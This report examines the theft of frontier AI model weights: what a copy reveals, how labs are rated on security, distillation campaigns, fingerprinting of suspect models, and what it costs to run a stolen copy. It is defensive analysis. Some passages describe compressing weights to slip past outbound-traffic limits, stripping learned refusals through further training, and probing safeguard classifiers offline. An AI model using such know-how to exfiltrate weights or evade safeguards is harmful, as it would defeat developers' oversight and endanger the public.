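# When a Rival Obtains an AI Developer's Model Weights: What Is Exposed and What Can Be Repaired

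## What model weights are and what a rival gains by copying them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. In a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Developers store the weights as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet.

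When a rival state or company copies a developer's secret weights, the developer has to work out what the rival can learn from them and what can still be changed. Armed forces have long faced the same problem when foreign intelligence services examine their captured equipment. The best-known case is the MiG-25 interceptor that a Soviet pilot flew to Japan in 1976. Losing a model is stranger than losing an aircraft because of how weights work.

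### One layer in six numbers

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Suppose that a layer takes two inputs, a and b, and computes two outputs:

- first output = 0.5a − 1.0b + 0.1
- second output = 2.0a + 0.25b − 0.5

With a = 1 and b = 2, the sums come to −1.4 and 2.0. Many networks then change negative results to zero, in which case this layer passes 0 and 2.0 to the next one. Running a trained model this way to produce outputs is called inference.

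Everything the layer has learned is stored in six numbers: 0.5, −1.0, 2.0, 0.25, 0.1 and −0.5. The architecture is the fixed structure they fit into, which consists of two inputs, two outputs, which number multiplies which input, and the rule about negatives. A thief needs both the numbers and the architecture. Someone who has the right six numbers but fills in the first four down the columns instead of across the rows gets 4.6 and 0 from the same inputs, and in effect has a different model.

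Training changes the numbers a little at a time. Suppose the second output should have been 1.5 instead of 2.0. The standard method shrinks the error by changing each number in proportion to the error times the input that the number multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the 2.0 becomes 1.95, the 0.25 becomes 0.15 and the −0.5 becomes −0.55, which lowers the output to 1.7. A real training run repeats these steps over enormous amounts of text, and the developer occasionally saves the numbers in a file called a checkpoint. "The weights" of a model may therefore mean any of several files, some saved partway through training and worth much less than the finished one.

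Training usually has a long general stage followed by post-training, which shapes the model's skills and conduct, including its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Post-training adjusts the same numbers, so anyone who copies the weights also copies that conduct. A safeguard classifier, by contrast, is a second model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs, and it can stay on the developer's servers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own document, the public model Fable 5 has exactly the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only because of its skill at cyberattack. The difference is a broader set of blocking classifiers around Fable 5, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's.

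The thief would also see more than any customer does. A customer has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and receive outputs. The thief would have white-box access and could inspect the weights and every intermediate result. In the small layer above, the customer sees a 0 and cannot tell whether the sum behind it was −1.4 or −0.01. The thief could see the −1.4 and calculate how far the inputs would have to move before the output changed.

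### What a copy saves the rival, and what it still needs

The most widely used work on the theft of weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development, including computing power, data and refinements to the training method. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND found that an attacker who has the weights needs only two other things to use them.

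One is computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for 2024 models, and even at a low price per token, a rival may not have enough of the right chips to run a current model at scale.

The other prerequisite is the architecture. RAND considered it harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize and that many employees need for their work. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, the RAND researcher who led the study, cautioned in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the exact architecture cannot always be inferred from the weights and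 that the thief also needs some skill in machine learning. He thought these obstacles were minor compared with the cost of training a model from scratch.

Once the model runs on the rival's own machines, most of the developer's protections no longer work, including monitoring of requests. The copied model still has the refusals it learned in post-training, but further training can remove them, as Nevo pointed out. The rival does not get the training data, the source code or the people, and the weights reveal only part of the developer's algorithmic insights, the know-how that would go into its next model.

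Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, gives a rival something weaker than a copy of the weights. It requires only a great many of the original model's answers. A company that distils a model can imitate some of its abilities but cannot inspect its internal computations. American officials have blurred this distinction. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* recounts that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier routes by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

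### Why a copy is unlike a captured aircraft

Unlike an air force that loses an aircraft, a developer whose weights a rival copies still has them and may not know about the copying. Its service runs as before. Keeping the weights softens the loss, but the rival can now study an exact duplicate of a system that customers are using, including its flaws.

The developer may not find out for a long time. RAND notes that most advanced intruders, including state services, stay in a network undetected for years. The SolarWinds operation began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then used it against more than 200 they had selected. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access, and that much of what they took has never become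 public.

The size of model weights helps a developer protect them. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes the company's weights as multi-terabyte files and lists limits on outgoing data among its controls. At two bytes per number, a common format, one terabyte holds 500 billion numbers. Copying a two-terabyte file out through a connection capped at 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days, which gives monitoring staff a chance to notice. The delay helps only on routes that the limits cover and somebody monitors.

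Some developers have apparently relied on much poorer evidence. In an account printed by the Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studied the laboratories' security, said that a security official at one laboratory had told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. The newspaper got the story at third hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the attitude was. The official's reasoning was also bad, because a state that had stolen a model for intelligence work would have good reason to keep it secret. A strong Chinese model wouldn't prove theft either, since its makers could have built it themselves or partly distilled it from the laboratory's model.

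A developer cannot get copied weights back, because deleting one copy leaves any others in place. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked "irreversibly". The clear case was Meta's language model in 2023, and the less clear one was a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

An incident at Anthropic shows how much easier it is to end unauthorised access when nobody has copied the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key gave access to several models, including, for roughly two weeks, Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about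 it. It could do so because nobody had taken the weights and every request still passed through systems that it or its vendors controlled. The same response would have achieved very little if the contractors had copied the weights.

### How well the laboratories guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, ranked by resources and skill. Its five security levels each describe what a developer needs to withstand the corresponding class. Level 1 is roughly the security of an average technology company with the protections that everyone has. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on laboratory security, summarises Level 3 as security that should stop criminal syndicates and insider threats but not states. Level 5 is meant to withstand the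 best-resourced state operations. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the higher levels are based on less certain judgements.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. Reuters, in a dispatch carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She added that reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control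 of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the companies' research.

Neither company responded to Reuters immediately, but the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* reports replies from both. OpenAI called protecting its models a core priority and pointed to several layers of defence, some of which use AI. Anthropic acknowledged that it must invest more and called the matter a national security issue on which companies and governments must work together. In the replies Politis reports, neither company disputes the rating.

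The anonymous claim hardly matters for Anthropic, because the company has said much the same itself. Its February risk report says its protections are not meant to stop states with novel chains of software exploits or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. (Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, its own label, which is separate from RAND's level 3.) Its August report added that no frontier developer yet meets the higher bar, according to rud.is. For OpenAI, the evidence comes from the two unnamed people and Rosen.

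Excluding insiders is a large omission. Nevo gave the example of a developer where 50 employees can read the weights and the employer is 98 percent sure of each, a figure he chose for illustration. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 50 are reliable is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance that somebody leaks is nearly two in three. Anthropic addresses this problem directly by requiring a second employee to approve access to weights, which means a thief must recruit or deceive a colleague.

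None of these accounts reports a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. *Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic*, an article on the Financial Times story by the Greek business site newmoney, points out that the rating assesses resilience and is not a finding that anyone has taken a model. Vice President Vance said in Paris in 2025 that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI", a remark Anthropic quotes in its position on open-weights models. But the quoted passage does not mention weights, and "AI" could cover anything from source code to distilled answers. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

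### What a responder has to find out

RAND's study is about prevention. It calls "planning for harm mitigation in case the model is exfiltrated" important but leaves it outside its scope. Given where the laboratories rank on RAND's security scale, that planning deserves more attention than it has had.

Much of it depends on time. The detection delay runs from the theft to the owner's discovery of it, and the repair time runs from the discovery until the changed system is in service. The rival's analysis time runs from the theft to the first usable weakness, countermeasure or copy. The exposure window is the period in which the rival can use a weakness that the owner has not yet repaired. In the simplest estimate, it equals the detection delay plus the repair time, minus the analysis time. If the owner takes 14 months to notice, as the victims of SolarWinds did, and two more to repair, a rival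 who needs six months to find a weakness can use it for ten months, or for eight if the repair is instant.

Someone who has to respond to a theft therefore needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order, since each depends on those before it:

1. What did the intruder copy, and when? Which model and which checkpoint, and did the architecture or any code go with it?
2. Can the rival run the copy, at what scale, and what is it worth to them?
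3. Which of the developer's design choices do the weights reveal?
4. Which weaknesses can the rival find by inspecting the copy, and which of those exist in systems still in service?
5. Which of them can the developer repair, and will the repair arrive before the rival can use them?
6. Whom must the developer tell, and what can it or a government do about whoever holds the copy?

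## Establishing what was taken

A responder begins with logs, the records of who opened which files and what left the network. The logs of a long intrusion usually have gaps, so the inventory needs one list of what the intruder certainly copied and another of what they could have reached. The second list is usually longer, and the developer has to plan for each item on it until evidence rules that item out.

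### Which file the intruder copied

The most important detail to record is which checkpoint was taken. If it was saved partway through training, the rival still has to pay for the rest. A checkpoint from the end of the general training stage, known as a base model, already has most of the finished model's knowledge. It continues whatever text it receives instead of answering questions, and it has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

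In March 2023, a Stanford group spent less than $600 turning the smallest of Meta's LLaMA base models into an assistant, using 52,000 training examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model. Developers now put far more into post-training, which gives models much of their skill at programming and other long tasks. A rival that takes only a base model therefore misses more today than it would have in 2023.

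Which checkpoint the rival took also affects how useful its research will be. If the copied file is identical to the one in service, the product has every flaw the rival finds in the copy. If the rival has a base model or an older version, later training may have removed some of its flaws and introduced others that the rival cannot see. The developer can check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code.

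The inventory should also record the weights' numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers commonly train at 16 bits and then round the weights to save memory, a step called quantization. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites RAND's observation that companies commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their full size. A thief who breaks into the machines that serve customers may therefore get a rounded copy, which takes less memory to run and closely matches the product. A break-in at research storage is more likely to yield the full-precision file, which is a better starting point for further training.

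### What went with the weights

The rest of the inventory covers the software and documents around the model.

| Item | What it is | How its loss changes the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Software that cuts text into fragments and gives each one a number | The weights are hard to use without it, so its loss saves the rival some work. It matters little if the developer has already published it. |
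| Serving code | Software that spreads the model over many chips and runs it | It contains the architecture, and it makes the copy quicker to start and cheaper to run. |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation | The damage is small, since the developer can rewrite them quickly. |
| Safeguard classifiers | Separate models that screen inputs or outputs | The rival can look for their blind spots without sending the developer a single request. |
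| Training code | Software that runs training and post-training | It gives the rival algorithmic insights for its own next model, and the developer cannot take those back. |
| Internal documents | Research notes, test results and plans | Test results may list known weaknesses, which shortens the rival's analysis time. |

Some of these items are more damaging when stolen together. A rival with the serving code and enough chips can run the stolen weights almost at once. If it also has the classifiers, it can rehearse an attack on the whole service on its own machines. A developer that has lost only the classifiers is better off, because it can retrain and replace them without changing the main model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same weights behind different classifiers, so an inventory there would have to record which set of classifiers the thief took.

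Documents and code are also harder to guard than weights because more people need them. In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in one repository. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. Some staff had warned the leadership that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

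OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of its code. The company and one of the five said OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. These accounts are compatible, because a company can guard its weights closely while leaving much of the know-how around them open to its whole staff. Most of the criticism is anonymous, but Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

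Outsiders have reached this kind of material more than once. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In 2023, an intruder took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said this person had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but those channels could still have exposed details about GPT-4 if staff discussed it there.

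An intruder and a victim may also describe the same breach differently. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data "included" some business contacts and a set of basic user records, which does not rule out other data. Responders should record the intruder's claims separately from what they can confirm from the logs.

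### What file size can and cannot prove

A developer can check a suspected theft by comparing the size of the weight file with the amount of data that left its network. The file's size in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes. The shortest possible transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed, so halving the bits per parameter halves that time.

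| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |

Suppose the logs show 700 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing traffic. That is too little for a copy of the weights at 16 or 8 bits but enough for one at 4 bits. If the intruder had only the slower connection for two days, they could not have sent even the 4-bit copy over it.

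Brown and colleagues found that weights can be compressed for transfer much further than ordinary practice suggests, which weakens any defence that relies on the file being too large to move easily.

The size of the effect on a frontier model is uncertain because Brown and colleagues ran their main experiments on small open models. Still, a responder can no longer treat a modest traffic total as proof that the weights were not taken. Network logs also won't record the theft if an employee carries the weights out on a storage drive.

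### Two leaks that became public

The leaks of 2023 and 2024 that RAND counted as irreversible show how much the inventory's details matter. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People downloaded them through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

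The leak was easy to recognise because the files carried LLaMA's name and people with Meta's official copy found that the two matched. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights, but copies kept circulating. The leak included the tokenizer, and Meta had published the code for running the models, so downloaders had everything they needed to run them. Within about another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop at 4 bits per parameter, which cut the file from roughly 14 gigabytes to 4.

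The second leak was harder to identify. In late January 2024 an anonymous user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model under the name "Miqu" and did not say where it came from. Users noticed that it expected prompts in the format used by the French company Mistral. They asked Miqu the same questions as Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its online service, and got very similar answers.

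Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection. He said an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2. The loss was smaller than it first appeared, because downloaders had an outdated model at reduced precision. Mensch did not explain whether the watermark had helped trace the leak. Because the copy came from a customer, Mistral's network may have been secure, and an inventory covering only the developer's machines would have missed the copy.

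### When the rival has only the answers

A rival's model can resemble the owner's without containing any of its weights. In distillation, the rival collects answers through customer accounts, so the evidence is in account records, not in the logs of the machines that store the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three such campaigns, in which Chinese laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

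Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching network addresses, payment and timing patterns, and the technical details attached to each request. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

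Four months later Anthropic made a larger accusation. In a letter to two American senators dated 10 June, which Reuters saw and The Standard (2026) reported, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy customer could easily produce, so an investigator has to compare accounts to see the campaign. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

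The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also made this charge on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

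Some details in the agencies' advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and long after the first releases of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the dates wrong. Either way, a responder should not use the advisory as a precise chronology.

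China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day as "baseless and without legal basis", according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models themselves. It did not answer Anthropic's specific claims about accounts and researchers. Anthropic published only a summary of its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

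For a responder, the practical difference is large. Brown and colleagues note that distillation usually produces a model that performs significantly worse than the original. Distillation also depends on the developer's service. The agencies advise companies to watch for coordinated accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Neither measure affects weights that are already on someone else's machines.

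### Testing a suspect model

If a suspicious model appears, the owner can test whether it was derived from the stolen weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the usual difficulty, which is that the owner has full access to its own model but may only be able to send queries to the suspect model. A good test has to detect a derived model even after the thief has modified it, without flagging models that were trained independently.

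If the owner can get the suspect's files, the most direct test is to compare the two sets of weights. Networks trained separately normally start from different random numbers and end with different weights, even if they behave alike. A copied layer that has had a little more training might contain 0.51, −0.98 and 2.02 where the original had 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0. Three weights could be this close by chance, but near-matches across billions of weights could not be a coincidence.

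Heavy modification makes this comparison less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that extensive further training, or removing whole parts of a network, can substantially change the weights. False accusations are also a risk. According to *SELF* (2025), some tests of a model's internals have high false-positive rates, and one older method allows a dishonest accuser to choose inputs that make unrelated models look alike. The test proposed in *SELF* avoids this manipulation because it uses only the weights and requires no inputs.

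An owner can check a suspect model for a planted trigger phrase using only queries. The owner trains its own model to give a specific, otherwise unlikely answer to a certain prompt, then sends that prompt to the suspect model. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) applies this method to a thief who holds the full weights and offers the model only as an online service. The thief may try to train the response away or block suspicious queries, so the triggers need to resemble ordinary text.

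The reported results are encouraging, but they come from small models. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the planted responses still worked after quantization, and most of the models kept them after further training on two public datasets. *ForgetMark* (2026) instead trains a model to avoid certain answers it would otherwise give. Its experiments used 100 prompts on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model. The experiments found almost no false alarms after calibration on unrelated models.

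The owner has to plant triggers in the weights before the theft and keep them secret. If the thief also took the internal document that lists them, the test may be useless, which is another reason to complete the inventory first.

Behavioural comparison needs no such preparation. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models respond to the same set of altered queries. For each of many questions, the owner might change a few words and record how each model's answer shifts. Users made a cruder comparison between Miqu's answers and those of Mistral Medium.

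Distillation makes these tests harder to interpret, because a model can inherit its weights from one source and its training answers from another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested this model and three other distilled ones with a fingerprint based on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. The similarity scores were all at least 0.9873 out of 1. An owner cannot tell from these scores alone how often the test would flag an innocent developer's model.

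Researchers use a separate group of tests to try to identify the model that supplied the training answers, a distinction that *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) makes explicitly. The results may be unclear because most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs, as *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges. A model could resemble Claude because it was trained on Claude's answers, on the answers of another model that learned from them, or on data similar to Claude's.

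*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports error rates for an especially difficult case, in which a thief uses stolen weights to train a different model and publishes only the second model's text. The researchers put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into two open models and trained a Llama model on text from each. Their detector flagged 79.2 and 81.1 percent of the resulting models' texts, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 percent for models trained on unwatermarked text.

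Those rates apply to single texts, but an owner can test many. If the owner tests 20 independent texts and makes an accusation only when the detector flags at least five, a 1.4 percent false-alarm rate gives a less than one in 100,000 chance of accusing an unrelated model, while a stolen one would almost always be flagged. Texts from the same model tend to resemble each other, so the real risk of error is higher. Even a correct detection doesn't prove theft if the developer serves the same watermarked weights to customers, because the rival's model could have picked up the pattern through ordinary distillation.

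Brown and colleagues favour a forensic watermark in the weights, which they found requires few resources and is reasonably robust. A developer that marked each stored copy differently could also tell which one had leaked. But all of these tests require access to a suspect model, which the responder will not have if an intelligence service keeps its copy on its own machines. In that case the responder has only the logs and the inventory to work from.

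## Judging whether the rival can run the copy and what it is worth

A responder who knows which files the intruder copied can start to estimate how much work the rival could get out of them. The best unit for this estimate is the agent, a separate running session of the model that works through a task with little supervision. A few dozen agents might be enough for a team of hackers, while a laboratory that wanted AI to do much of its research would want many thousands.

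### What it takes to run a large model

The rival needs accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, with enough combined memory to hold all the weights. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so engineers usually split every layer across several, which then exchange intermediate results about twice per layer. A model with 61 layers therefore needs about 122 exchanges for each token. If each exchange took a thousandth of a second, the exchanges alone would limit an agent to about eight tokens a second.

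Links between accelerators inside one server are much faster than links between cities. If a rival split each layer of the model across machines in different cities, a single token could take seconds. A rival with poor connections can instead give each machine its own block of consecutive layers. The machines then exchange data far less often, but each agent works more slowly.

Serving software is less of an obstacle. Free programs such as vLLM run most of the leading models with published weights. If the stolen model has an unusual architecture, the rival has to write whatever code those programs lack, unless it also took the developer's serving code. Adapting the model to a different make of chip takes more work. Electricity hardly matters for one server but seriously constrains a rival running thousands.

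### A worked example

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, can stand in for a stolen model. With a trillion parameters, it is one of the larger models that anyone can download. It uses only about 32 billion parameters for any one token, but the set changes from token to token, so all trillion have to be in memory.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | About 600 gigabytes | Moonshot's release, with most weights at 4 bits |
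| Accelerator | Nvidia H200, with 141 gigabytes of memory that it reads at 4.8 terabytes a second | Nvidia's specification; the choice of chip is an assumption |
| Text each agent keeps in view | 50,000 tokens | Assumption |
| Memory for each token of that text | 70 kilobytes | Calculation from the published architecture |
| Share of the maximum reading speed achieved | 50 percent | Assumption |
| Power for a server with eight accelerators | 10 kilowatts, plus 30 percent for cooling | Assumption, close to Nvidia's stated maximum before cooling |
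| Rent | $3 per accelerator per hour | Assumption |

Five accelerators could hold the weights, but the standard server has eight, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Each agent working on 50,000 tokens of text needs another 3.5 gigabytes. The weights and 100 such agents take up 950 gigabytes, so they fit on one server with some working space left.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the accelerators can read their memory. They have to read nearly all of those 950 gigabytes to produce one more token for each of the 100 agents. At their combined maximum of 38.4 terabytes a second, this takes about 25 milliseconds, so each agent could write about 40 tokens a second. At half that speed, each agent writes 20 tokens a second and the server produces 2,000.

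| Simultaneous agents | Servers | Accelerators | Tokens per second | Power with cooling | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 2,000 | 13 kilowatts | $24 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 800 | 200,000 | 1.3 megawatts | $2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 20 million | 130 megawatts | $240,000 |

The rent is about a third of a cent per thousand tokens, consistent with RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent. The table assumes that all the agents write constantly, and it leaves out the work of reading new documents, which could add a lot.

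The larger totals are probably too high because the table gives every server a full copy of the weights. If ten servers with fast links shared one copy, each would hold 60 gigabytes of weights and have room for about 250 agents at the same speed. A million agents would then need about 32,000 accelerators instead of 80,000.

A stolen frontier model may be much larger than Kimi K2.5. Dean (2025) predicted in *Security Forecast* that the leading American model would take up 8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter by December 2026. Just holding that file in memory would take 57 H200s, or eight servers, which together rent for less than $200 an hour. A state could easily afford that, and a criminal group could afford it for a while.

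A million agents would require one of the world's larger data centres, and a Chinese operator would have to obtain the chips despite American export controls. The responder should therefore assume a state can run the copy, and focus on estimating how many agents it can spare the chips for.

### What the rival might do with it

The owner's safeguards do not constrain whoever holds the weights. The computer scientist Justin Cappos explains this about open-weight models in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

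Cyber operations need little hardware, and Chinese intelligence has shown an interest in the cyber capabilities of American models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen presented them as a threat to China but did not accuse anyone of using them against it. A stolen model of this kind would be most useful early on, because the owner and its customers can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

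Military analysts could use a stolen copy on a closed network to work on secret documents without sending them to a foreign company. Open-weight models already allow that. The Chinese military uses American ones, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. For this use, the stolen copy's only advantage over open-weight models would be any difference in quality.

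Selling the copy looks less attractive. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as a hasty list of motives, Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but he doubts they are worth much when open models are close behind. He also thinks a thief would struggle to sell access online, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Another problem for a seller is that every buyer could resell the file.

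A state would earn nothing by releasing the weights publicly and would lose its advantage. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do so because the release would harm the state diplomatically and the owner could identify the model with a planted trigger phrase. He thinks activists who believe all models should be open are more likely to release the weights, though he doubts they could steal them.

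Finally, the rival could use the copy for its own AI research. It could use the agents as programmers and research assistants, or distil the copy into a smaller model that is cheaper to run, as the Cipher Brief article points out. In the worked example, one server generates a billion tokens in under six days. American agencies say Chinese companies have distilled billions of tokens since late 2024. A company with the weights could match that in weeks without needing accounts that could be blocked.

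### How quickly a copy loses value

People who doubt that stolen weights are worth much point to free open-weight models. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

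Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on this index in January 2026, slightly below the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier. The uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If those estimates are roughly right, someone who stole GPT-5 on its release date would have had about half a year before a comparable model became available for free.

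A responder can use the lag to roughly estimate the thief's lead over everyone who uses free models. The lead is the lag, minus the time since the model's release, minus the time the thief needs to copy the file and get it running. If the lag is four months, the model came out two months before the theft, and the thief needs six weeks, the lead is about two weeks.

This result depends heavily on the lag, and four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. With a lag of eight months, the thief in the example would be ahead for four and a half months instead of two weeks. The post also notes that the larger figure may be too high, because testers often run Chinese open models through outside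 hosting companies to keep their questions private, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. By contrast, Moonshot claims that its newer open model, Kimi K3, is better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

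Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. On the same index, however, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A thief would presumably take the best model available, so the relevant lag is the time until an open model matches that one, which nobody knows when the theft happens.

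The copy's worth also depends on which models the rival already has. A state without a strong AI industry has to compare the copy with whatever it can download, while a leading Chinese laboratory would compare it with its own unpublished models. None of these figures measure how useful the copy is for finding flaws in a model that is still in service.

### Why an unreleased model may be worth more

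Banerjee and the Cipher Brief article both describe unreleased models as the better target. Banerjee imagines a future model, "GPT-8", that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it and speed up its own research by the same factor. He adds that an unreleased model without this effect might not be worth much more than any other.

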